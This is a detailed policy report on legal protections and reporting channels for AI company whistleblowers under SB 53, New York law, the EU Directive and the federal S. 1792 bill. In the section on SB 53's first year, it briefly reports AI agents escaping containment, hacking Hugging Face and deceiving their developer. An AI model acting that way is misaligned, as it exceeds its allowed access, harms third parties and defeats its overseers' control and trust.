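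The amendments also show how a statute can weaken. No company can rewrite SB 53 alone, but trade groups and companies discussed the bill with Wiener before the final vote, and they can ask the legislature to change it. State officials must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", which gives companies and their staff a chance to lobby. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it.

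The last major criticism is that the state may lack the power to act on a report. If a researcher describes a serious danger but no violation, LawAI finds no clear mandate for the attorney general to intervene. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, lacks clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and no federal agency has established authority over these risks. Ganz and Koch reply that the duty to handle such reports will at least force the state to build expertise, and the attorney general has announced plans to hire an AI expert. That would help officials understand a warning, but they would still need legal grounds to act on it. A lawsuit the attorney general filed in November suggests what those grounds might be.

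### New York and the European Union

New York relies on a general whistleblower statute, section 740 of its Labor Law, to protect AI staff. Since August 2026, the European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. This protection applies through the national laws that implement the Directive.

| | California | New York | European Union |
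|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Current and former workers, contractors, shareholders, board members; relatives in some cases |
| Danger that breaks no law | Catastrophic risk only, and only covered employees | Any substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | No general protection |
| Telling the employer first | Not required | Usually required before going to a public body | Not required |
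| Going public | No express protection | No protection | Protected in limited circumstances |

New York law would protect both the engineer and the contractor in the cases above better. Section 740 applies regardless of job title, and LawAI notes that it covers the risk of significant harm to even one person. Section 740 also counts members of Congress as a public body. The duty to tell the employer first is a disadvantage, but the law waives it in some situations, such as imminent and serious danger. The maximum civil penalty is $10,000, as in California, but a court can add punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously.

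According to Winshell, OpenAI and a super PAC lobbied New York's governor to align the state's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, with SB 53. The final law kept some stronger provisions and left whistleblower protection to section 740, a general law. That may have served whistleblowers better than a special AI chapter, because section 740 has no AI definitions for the industry to narrow. Its main drawback is that a researcher employed in San Francisco generally cannot use it.

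The EU Directive protects only reports of breaches, but this limits it less than a comparison with section 1107.1 suggests. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, whereas SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose how they manage risks and to follow what they publish. Leaving a serious danger unaddressed can therefore itself breach the AI Act, so a European contractor who saw a developer ignore a biological risk could make a protected report even if the developer's framework didn't mention that risk.

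The Directive also allows people to go public if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if the authorities fail to act in time. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might report concerns to the EU's AI Office, which has opened a reporting channel. The AI Office could act on the information, but a European law would offer little help to someone fired by an American employer in California. The Directive does not cover Google DeepMind's London staff either, because Britain has left the EU.

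### The first year

The first public accusation under SB 53 came from an outside watchdog group, the Midas Project, which alleged in February that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without following its own safety framework. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports the company's denial. The dispute was partly about whether the model could act autonomously for long periods. OpenAI, which admitted it had no definitive way to measure this, relied on substitute tests and expert judgment. In a post on X quoted by Fortune, Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that OpenAI's defence treated the framework's wording as ambiguous, but that it did not look ambiguous to him. An employee who reported the release would need only reasonable cause to believe it broke the framework, even if a court later preferred OpenAI's reading.

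In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two older laws in its heading, the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how well it contained its models, and that it admitted losing control of AI agents over 80 times during testing. OpenAI has not yet answered the allegations in court. If the court accepts the nuisance claim, the attorney general could act on dangers even when no specific safety rule has been broken, which would partly answer LawAI's criticism.

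The incidents also show how little SB 53 requires companies to report. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, and a cyberattack that causes less than $1 billion in damage usually doesn't qualify either. Some of the escapes might qualify because the models deceived their developer, but companies probably did not have to file incident reports for many others.

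That makes insiders more important. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports Bonta's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who tells investigators about other incidents, if the employee reasonably believes the company broke the law. House Democrats say two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring months before the attack. Under SB 53, their protection would depend on whether they were covered employees who saw a catastrophic risk, or whether they had reason to think the company was violating its framework or misleading the public.

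Four advocacy groups also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November to halt further AI development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on the Unfair Competition Law. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's $1 million penalties, so private groups need another legal basis for suing.

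No retaliation suit under section 1107.1, SB 53's whistleblower provision, appears to have become public by early December. The closest case is that of Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who sued the company and SpaceX in June. Kim says xAI fired him for repeatedly raising safety concerns about its chatbot Grok, including that it might spread information about weapons of mass destruction. But he left in September 2025 (Сизов, 2026, *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*), more than three months before SB 53 took effect, so he will have to rely on older law. His case may show how much protection an AI employee has without section 1107.1.

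Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature and the governor yearly totals of covered employees' reports. A low total could mean that staff see few catastrophic dangers, or that they do not expect a report to achieve anything. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of frontier developers' employees in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

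## The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and how similar laws have worked

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would protect AI staff in every state. The bill is short and has sponsors from both parties, but Congress has not passed it. Similar federal laws have covered finance and aviation for more than twenty years, and their record offers some evidence of what AI staff could expect from this one.

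### What the bill would protect

Workers could report an "AI security vulnerability", which means any security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. An engineer who finds that too many people can copy a model's weights could report this without having to estimate what a thief might do with the weights.

They could also report an "AI violation", which can be a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law required a response. Unlike SB 53, the bill sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. Federal employees have long been protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger", and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read the phrase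 as requiring a catastrophe. But in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) write that the phrase would probably exclude fears about highly speculative future harm.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job, and they need only a reasonable belief that they are reporting a vulnerability or violation. This would help two people in the SB 53 examples. The engineer who saw that a model could help novices build a biological weapon could report that danger without first looking for a false statement by his employer. The contractor who found that managers had ignored the company's safety framework would also be protected, but only if she reported the resulting danger, because ignoring the framework breaks California law but not federal law.

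The bill would protect staff who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect staff who report inside the company to a supervisor or anyone with authority to investigate or stop the problem. It wouldn't protect disclosures to journalists or to private evaluators such as METR.

Workers could not waive these rights by contract, and employers could not require arbitration before a worker seeks relief. Federal law currently stops most states from offering the protection against forced arbitration, which is one of the strongest reasons to want a federal statute.

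### From the Labor Department to a jury

Suppose a researcher tells a Senate committee that her company is ignoring a dangerous test result, and the company dismisses her three weeks later. Her case would go through these steps:

1. **Complaint.** She files a complaint with the Labor Department. S. 1792 borrows the procedure from a 2000 law for airline workers, which allows only 90 days to file. The bill sets no separate deadline for this step, so she should assume that she has 90 days.
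2. **Investigation.** The burden of proof works as it does under SB 53. Once she shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.
3. **Preliminary order and hearing.** If investigators find reasonable cause to believe her, the department can order the company to take her back while the case continues. Either side can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge.
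4. **Federal court.** If the department has not issued a final decision after 180 days, and she has not caused the delay in bad faith, she can sue in a federal district court and have a jury decide.

The bill also includes a six-year limit, but that one applies to the lawsuit. A worker who relied on the six-year limit and missed the first step could lose her claim.

If she wins, the company must reinstate her with the same seniority, pay twice her lost wages with interest, and compensate her for other losses, including legal costs. However, much of an AI researcher's pay is in shares, and back pay may not include those that haven't vested. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported data that put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. The paper warns that the law on whether back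 pay includes unvested shares is limited and contested.

If half of the researcher's $557,000 a year is equity and her case takes two years, she loses about $1.1 million in total pay, half of it cash. Doubling her back pay would give her about $1.1 million if back pay covers only cash, which is what she lost, or $2.2 million if it also includes equity. Neither figure allows for a rise in the share price, so she could still end up well short if the company did well while she was away.

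### Where the bill stands

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu sponsored a companion bill in the House, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025). Neither bill has become law.

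In June 2026 Grassley and Coons tried a faster route, proposing nearly identical text as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate's version stalled when a vote of 50 to 46 failed to bring it to the floor, as the Project On Government Oversight's *POGO's FY27 NDAA Recommendations, Revisited* explains. The amendment therefore lost its natural chance for a vote, and negotiators could write the final bill from only the House text and the Senate committee's text.

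In October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing those two versions in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A month later, in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged lawmakers to leave out provisions that would hurt the AI chip industry. The negotiators can still add the whistleblower amendment, but they don't have to. If Congress hasn't passed S. 1792 when its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill dies and Grassley would have to introduce it again.

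A third proposal is the Great American AI Act, a much broader discussion draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and submit to audits, and section 113 would protect whistleblowers. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors had not formally introduced it, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours of its release. Industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

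In July, members of both parties introduced a narrower bill drawn from the draft, the FRONTIER Act, which proposes audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee to consider the bill in September and to add rules on containing models (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The bill has not become law either.

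### What would happen to state law

S. 1792 contains no clause on state law, so staff in California and New York could use their state's protections alongside the federal ones. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) would take away some state protections for three years by barring states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. General laws, common law remedies and laws about deployed models would still apply.

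The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 among the laws that the draft would "federalize". In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum also expects preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, to affect these three most.

California staff would keep some protection under Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which should survive because it applies to every industry. It protects reports of both federal and state violations. The draft would require large developers, under federal law, to follow their own safety frameworks, so an engineer could still report a company that ignored its framework.

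The provision at risk is section 1107.1, which protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger even if no law has been broken. California could argue that the section regulates employment, not model development. But it applies only to frontier developers, and the draft's sponsors say they want federal whistleblower standards like those in SB 53.

Section 113 of the draft may not replace what California would lose. It copies most of S. 1792 but defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law, dropping the clauses on unaddressed dangers and security vulnerabilities. Section 113 also mentions disclosures protected by the statute for federal employees. Those protected disclosures include reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, so the reference might restore part of what was dropped, but it is unclear whether a private company's staff could rely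 on rules written for civil servants. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions only reports that a company has violated federal AI law. The draft also leaves out the notice of rights and the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires.

A safety researcher in San Francisco could therefore be worse off under a law presented as protecting whistleblowers. The displacement would last only three years, but many staff may lose their leverage in that time and then be poorly placed to demand better state laws.

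In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but "net-negative as written" because of the preemption. In an earlier letter supporting S. 1792, Transparency International U.S. (2025) and its allies rejected any deal that gave up states' power to regulate AI in exchange for whistleblower protection. One of their reasons was that removing state laws would leave staff with fewer violations to report.

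Such a deal is plausible because Obernolte sponsors the House companion to S. 1792 and led an earlier attempt to suspend state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. Staff who support a federal bill should ask for a sentence keeping state whistleblower protections in force.

### Gaps in the wording

The most serious complaint about S. 1792 concerns the words "failure to appropriately respond". Gitau and colleagues say that no other federal whistleblower law contains such a test. A worker might have to show both that a danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, such as adding a filter that users can easily bypass.

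The wording also might not clearly protect early warnings, the most useful reports, unless the danger involves a security lapse or a breach of federal law. If a tester finds a danger and tells her manager the same day, the company has not yet had time to respond. The reasonable-belief standard might not help her, because she doesn't believe that the company has failed to respond. Deleting the words would solve both problems.

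Gitau and colleagues propose other changes, several of which existing laws already contain:

- **Outside evaluators:** protect people who get access to a developer's models under a written agreement, even if the developer doesn't pay them.
- **Visas:** treat withdrawing a worker's visa sponsorship as retaliation, and let the worker stay in the country while the complaint is pending.
- **Timing:** presume retaliation if the company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, as California does, unless the company proves otherwise.
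- **Gag clauses:** forbid contracts that discourage protected reports, as the SEC already does for securities violations.
- **Going public:** protect public disclosure if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious.
- **Fines:** allow penalties of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation.

The fine would change a company's calculations most. Anthropic's revenue was about $35 billion in the year to September, so a fine of 1% would be about $350 million. Without the fine, a company that dismissed the researcher in the example would risk paying perhaps $2 million plus some legal fees. Managers who expect her report to delay a major release could consider that a small expense.

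Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* proposes also protecting reports that a company has ignored its own safety procedures. Luskin's example is OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni, which employees reported to the press. Without this change, the bill would cover such reports only if the lapse broke federal law or left a serious danger unaddressed.

### The case against the bill

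Bullock and Arnold found very little vocal opposition to S. 1792 in mid-2025, but companies still have reason to worry about the bill's breadth. Its definition of AI covers most machine learning, so it would apply to a bank that uses a model to approve loans as well as to OpenAI. An employee who expected to lose her job for poor work could report a vague danger and then threaten to sue. The "substantial and specific" test should defeat the weakest claims, but the company would still have to pay lawyers to fight them.

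Companies also worry that whistleblowers will expose their secrets. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company steal a rival's methods by hiring the rival's staff. S. 1792 reduces this risk by limiting who may receive a report. But it does not create the secure government office for AI reports that the institute recommends, and a small agency or a congressional office may protect technical secrets poorly.

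The bill protects only a "lawful act", which creates a related risk for staff. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act may not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. If a researcher revealed a secret training method to explain such a danger, the company could argue that the researcher broke trade secret law and so lost the bill's protection. Congress could prevent this by extending the immunity to every report the bill protects.

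Critics of SB 53 objected that it gives officials no power to stop a release that a worker has reported as dangerous, and S. 1792 also has this weakness. The objection applies less to Congress, which can hold hearings and demand documents without a new law. It is a better argument for adding an enforcement power than for leaving whistleblowers unprotected.

### What happened under Sarbanes-Oxley

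The closest test of S. 1792's approach is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting fraud at Enron. It bars listed companies from punishing employees who report certain kinds of fraud. It uses the same airline-law procedure and the same 180-day wait before a lawsuit, and Grassley helped write its whistleblower provision too.

Workers rarely won. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), by the law professor Richard Moberly, analysed all 700-plus decisions the Labor Department made under the provision in its first three years. Excluding settlements and withdrawals, investigators decided for the worker in 13 of 361 cases (3.6%). At the next stage, administrative law judges did so in 6 of 93 (6.5%).

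The results may partly reflect many weak complaints and companies settling the strongest ones. But Moberly found that officials also often rejected cases because they thought the law did not cover the worker, the employer or the type of report, so they never decided why the company had dismissed the person. The officials read the law narrowly and sometimes misapplied it. Gitau and colleagues cite Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy, who complained that the department had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary of a listed company.

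Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court extended it to contractors' employees in 2014, in *Lawson v. FMR*. Settling who was covered took twelve years. AI researchers may have lost their leverage by 2030, so they can't count on courts and later amendments to fix a badly worded statute in time.

Later Labor Department figures for all the whistleblower laws the department administers show a similar pattern. In the 2010s, its investigators found for the worker in roughly 2% of completed cases, while about a fifth ended in a settlement. The right to complain therefore gives workers some bargaining power, even though they rarely win formally. But settlements are usually private, so an employee may get compensation without the public learning about the danger.

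S. 1792 avoids the subsidiary problem because it defines an employer as anyone in business who pays the worker. This matters in AI, where a researcher may work for a subsidiary or through an agency. Evaluators from organisations such as METR would still lack protection. The phrase "appropriately respond" would also give officials a new reason to dismiss a case without asking why the worker lost her job.

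### Rewards and deterrence

A law can also pay people to report. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales tested whether payment matters. They traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was known, the person was dismissed, left under pressure or lost responsibilities.

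They then compared healthcare with other industries. Much healthcare fraud cheats the government, and under the False Claims Act a person who exposes such fraud can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% elsewhere. The share exposed by employees did not rise after Sarbanes-Oxley protected their jobs, although the study covered only a short period after the law. Healthcare also differs from other industries in ways besides its rewards, and the study could include only frauds that were eventually exposed. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that rewards lead some people to report fraud when job protection alone would not.

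Reward programmes also produce large cases. Luskin reports that whistleblowers' tips led the government to recover nearly $53 billion in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023, about 70% of the total. Bullock and Arnold put the SEC's awards at more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people, an average of about $5 million. These totals don't show how much the government would have discovered without the tips. But a $5 million award can replace several years of an AI researcher's pay, while twice the researcher's cash wages may not.

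Whistleblower laws may also prevent misconduct, because managers who expect someone to report them have a reason to behave. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, 2022) examined the effect of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which introduced the SEC's rewards and strengthened protection against retaliation. Some companies already faced similar incentives because they were partly owned by the pension funds of states with false claims laws. Compared with those companies, the ones newly exposed to such incentives became 12% to 22% less likely to commit accounting fraud.

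Because Dodd-Frank combined rewards with protection, the study cannot separate their effects. Jaron Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (2017) comes closer to testing protection alone. Wilde followed companies whose employees had filed Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and found that they later misreported less and took fewer risks with tax than similar companies. Few of the employees won their cases, so a complaint may influence a company even when it fails. Complaints may also attract auditors and journalists, whose attention could explain some of the improvement.

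### What carries over to AI

In the fraud cases, money had usually gone missing or the accounts were wrong, so investigators could later check whether the employee had been right. An AI researcher, by contrast, may report that a model could help someone build a weapon. If the company fixes the problem or gets lucky, nothing happens, and the warning can look exaggerated. S. 1792's reasonable-belief standard is therefore essential. Staff should also record the test results and what managers knew at the time, because there may never be a disaster that confirms their account.

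Rewards are harder to apply to AI because they normally come out of fines or recovered money, and there is neither when a danger breaks no law. Even when there is a violation, the reward can be too small. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, so a 30% share would be $300,000, less than the median Anthropic engineer earns in a year. The Great American AI Act draft allows fines of up to $1 million a day, so a 10% to 30% share of the maximum fine for a 60-day violation would be $6 million to $18 million. To reward warnings about lawful dangers, Congress would need to create a fixed award from public funds, perhaps paid only if an expert panel finds the warning credible.

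The deterrence findings apply only partly to AI companies. Managers stop committing fraud when exposure would bring prosecution or a fine. If releasing a dangerous model is legal, exposure brings bad publicity and perhaps a hearing, which may deter a company less. The findings apply better to security lapses and breaches of federal law.

Automation would also weaken the remedies. Reinstatement is worth little to a researcher whose job AI is about to take over. Her employer could also argue that back pay should stop when it would have laid her off anyway. If a court agreed and that date was six months after her dismissal, she would receive double back pay for only those six months, even if her case took two years. A reward does not depend on how long the job would have lasted, so automation would reduce its value much less.

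### What staff can do for the bill

AI employees' evidence has already helped to shape this bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that when 22 groups asked the chair of the Senate committee to support S. 1792, they cited the AI employees who had publicly complained in 2024 about gag agreements and retaliation. The bill will probably need attention from new sponsors in January, and staff who prepare now could influence both its wording and its chances of passing.

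Testimony is most useful when it shows where current law fails. A tester can describe a serious danger that involved no violation of law, which gives Congress a reason to protect reports of danger. An engineer can explain how vesting works and why double back pay may not make up for the shares a fired employee loses. Former employees with vested shares have the least to lose by testifying in public. Current staff could first ask a lawyer which parts of their testimony existing law protects, since S. 1792 cannot protect them until it passes.

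Staff can also ask their employers to endorse the bill. No frontier developer appears among the endorsers in Coons' announcement or the signatories of the 22 groups' letter, so an endorsement from OpenAI or Anthropic would be news. A general statement of support for whistleblowers would achieve little, because the company could still lobby for a weaker text. Employees should ask for a letter to the committee that supports named provisions, including the ban on forced arbitration, and opposes trading them for preemption. The company could change its mind later, but staff need the endorsement to last only until Congress votes, because the company could not revoke the law once it passed.

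The third contribution is evidence of retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost no one can prove that OpenAI's dismissal of a safety executive in January was retaliation, and the facts of October's dismissals remain in dispute. One contested case rarely persuades a legislator who is inclined to believe the company, but ten accounts of employees who reported a concern, were excluded and were then dismissed would be harder to discount. Workers could give a lawyer dated notes of what they reported, to whom, and what changed afterwards, along with any written reasons the company gave. They should not copy confidential files to build the record, because that would give the company a legitimate reason to dismiss them. The lawyer could combine the accounts and remove identifying details before giving them to the committee, so that no single employee has to serve as the public example.

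## Anonymous reporting channels

Evidence that staff give to a lawyer may take months to reach a committee. A tester who sees a dangerous result a week before a release needs a faster channel, and may not want to give her name. Since January, California has required the largest AI companies to let their safety staff report such dangers anonymously inside the company. Some developers already had their own channels, and staff can also turn to government offices and nonprofits.

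### What California requires

California's *SB 53* requires large frontier developers to run a "reasonable internal process" through which a covered employee can anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law's transparency rules. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response, and must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter.

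Directors therefore see what staff reported, which makes it hard for them to claim later that they didn't know. But if they do nothing, the company doesn't have to tell anyone else. The attorney general's yearly totals will count only reports that reach that office.

If a report accuses a director or officer of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. But the law doesn't expressly forbid sharing it, so an accused chief executive might still read the report.

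The word "reasonable" gives companies a lot of discretion. LawAI points out that a company could put its lawyers, whose duty is to the company, in charge of the channel, or an executive whom a report might accuse. The penalty of up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's transparency rules does not apply to running a poor channel or failing to provide one.

The channel is also open to some employees whom SB 53 does not protect from retaliation. An employee may use it if she believes in good faith, which roughly means honestly, that she has information about a danger or breach. SB 53 forbids retaliation against her only if she also has "reasonable cause" for the belief. Suppose a safety engineer reads a colleague's joke about a model copying its own weights, takes it seriously and reports it. He may use the channel, but if the company works out who he is and dismisses him, he probably has no claim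 under SB 53's whistleblower section. A tester who has seen alarming results herself will usually meet both standards. The gap matters more for early warnings, when the reporter has only a small part of the evidence.

SB 53 might also not protect a report to a compliance officer about a danger that breaks no law, because the officer may be neither the employee's superior nor a covered employee. A court would probably protect the reporter anyway, since SB 53 requires the channel and requires courts to interpret the law liberally, but staff could ask the company to remove the doubt in writing.

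### How OpenAI handles a report

In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) called OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's. AIWI is a nonprofit that supports AI insiders and campaigns for companies to publish such policies.

Suppose an OpenAI tester discovers that her team skipped a test required by the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), she can report this to the Compliance team through the Integrity Line, an online service that lets the company ask her questions without learning her name. OpenAI says it cannot access metadata that would identify her.

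The next step depends on how Compliance classifies her report. It could fit either of two categories, since OpenAI treats an intentional violation of its safety policies as "misconduct" but gives noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an example of an "AI safety concern".

If the report alleges misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days. The company checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who collects documents, interviews people and takes the findings to a manager. Unless there are extenuating circumstances, the tester gets an update within 30 days.

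If a tester raises a safety concern, Compliance asks experts on the subject whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can close the matter on that basis or escalate it to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is "not considered a formal investigation". It promises to tell the tester when the review ends, but sets no deadline.

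One argument for handling safety concerns this way is that informed people often disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release, and a compliance officer is poorly placed to overrule them. But a review of who made the decision is little help if the right people had all the information and still chose recklessly. AIWI found no way for a dissatisfied reporter to appeal.

AIWI also noted that OpenAI's policy does not commit the company to SB 53's monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may provide both in practice, but an employee reading the policy would not know to expect them.

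In other ways OpenAI goes further than the law. It appears to let everyone who works for it, including contractors, use the anonymous channel. It also promises not to retaliate against anyone who reasonably believes that a safety concern needs more attention, which is much easier to show than reasonable cause to believe in a catastrophic risk. But AIWI warns that such promises generally create no enforceable rights unless a company expressly says so.

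### Other developers' channels

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes how staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, at that time cofounder Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concern that officer. Both understand the framework and have the power to act, but they are also senior managers of the company whose conduct is being reported.

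Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published. Its *Voluntary Commitments* lists two more routes for safety concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting improvements. AIWI credits Anthropic as the first frontier developer to publicly commit to monitoring how well its channel works. Anthropic had already informally given the evaluator METR some information about the channel's use, but had not committed to publishing regular figures.

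In November 2025, before either of these policies came out, the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave eight developers scores out of 10. Google got 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba got 0.5 or less.

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all received full marks for letting anonymous reporters exchange messages with investigators. They scored much lower on handling reports after receiving them. No company scored anything for acknowledging reports within seven days, offering an appeal or measuring whether its system worked.

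Small differences in these scores mean little, partly because the institute relied on some information that outsiders could not check. Google said in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that its code of conduct was public but several policies covering whistleblowing were internal. Google ranked first in this comparison, but AIWI's *AI Companies* cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google in the bottom three.

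### Reporting outside the company

A covered employee who distrusts the company's channel can call the California attorney general's hotline instead. The hotline's confidentiality rule covers only the initial review, and LawAI is concerned about the lack of firmer guarantees. SB 53 lets the attorney general pass reports to lawmakers, the governor and federal or state agencies. Officials must first weigh the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but the risk of exposing the reporter is not on that list. SB 53 also does not require officials to tell the reporter what they did.

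The EU AI Office, which helps enforce the AI Act, launched a secure reporting tool in November 2025, according to Transformer. The tool is most useful to someone who can point to a breach of the Act. The EU's Whistleblower Directive gives companies and national authorities seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to provide feedback. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* cites these deadlines as a model for California.

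An employee who isn't sure whether there is anything to report can use AIWI's service, Third Opinion. The employee writes a question that reveals no confidential information, such as whether failing a certain kind of test is a sign of danger. According to OAISIS, which set up the service, questions arrive over Tor, a network that hides where a message came from. The employee and AIWI choose independent experts together, and AIWI passes on their answers. If the employee is still worried, AIWI finds organisations that can give legally privileged advice, which the employer generally cannot force them to disclose.

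AIWI can't make a company hand over documents, and SB 53 doesn't expressly protect what staff tell AIWI. Careful wording matters because OpenAI counts unauthorised disclosure to third parties and using unapproved communication channels as misconduct.

AIWI recommends consulting an independent lawyer before reporting a serious concern internally. It cites SEC figures in which 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported inside their company. Most whistleblowers start there, though, including about 75% of the people who received SEC awards in 2021. The two figures describe different groups, so the real difference in risk is unknown. If they described the same group, internal reporters would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who went straight to the SEC. A higher risk is still plausible, because a company can't punish someone for a report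 it doesn't know about.

The law can also treat internal and external reports differently. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation does not cover people who report securities violations only to their employer. SB 53 protects both kinds of report, so covered employees in California have less reason to avoid reporting internally.

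### Whether staff know and trust the channels

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers, and says a large share did not know or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to its separate survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said managers automatically learned who had attended whistleblowing training, which would give staff a reason to skip it.

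These accounts are evidence of real obstacles but not of how common they are. AIWI does not say how many people took part, and employees who distrust their company may be more likely to answer a whistleblower group's questions. In a newer survey developed with Coventry University, AIWI invites staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to describe which channels they know and what stops them from speaking up. AIWI plans to publish a report but not to compare the companies.

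A company could measure awareness more reliably itself. AIWI suggests quizzing a random sample of staff and counting the training as effective only if 90% of them answer at least 80% of the questions correctly. Staff could ask the company now to run this test and publish the result.

### How anonymity fails in a small team

Software can hide a reporter's name and internet address, but the report itself can reveal who wrote it. Suppose a report draws on two documents. Forty people saw one, 12 saw the other, and only five saw both. Anyone with the access records can tell that the reporter is probably one of those five. If the report also mentions a remark from a meeting that only two of the five attended, the reporter is probably one of those two.

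Management can harm the reporter without being certain who made the report. It could move all five people to other projects, which would punish the reporter and cut off four potential witnesses. If it dismisses the reporter, anonymity can help the company in court, because the company can deny knowing who made the report. The reporter should therefore keep the channel's case number and login, which can prove authorship later.

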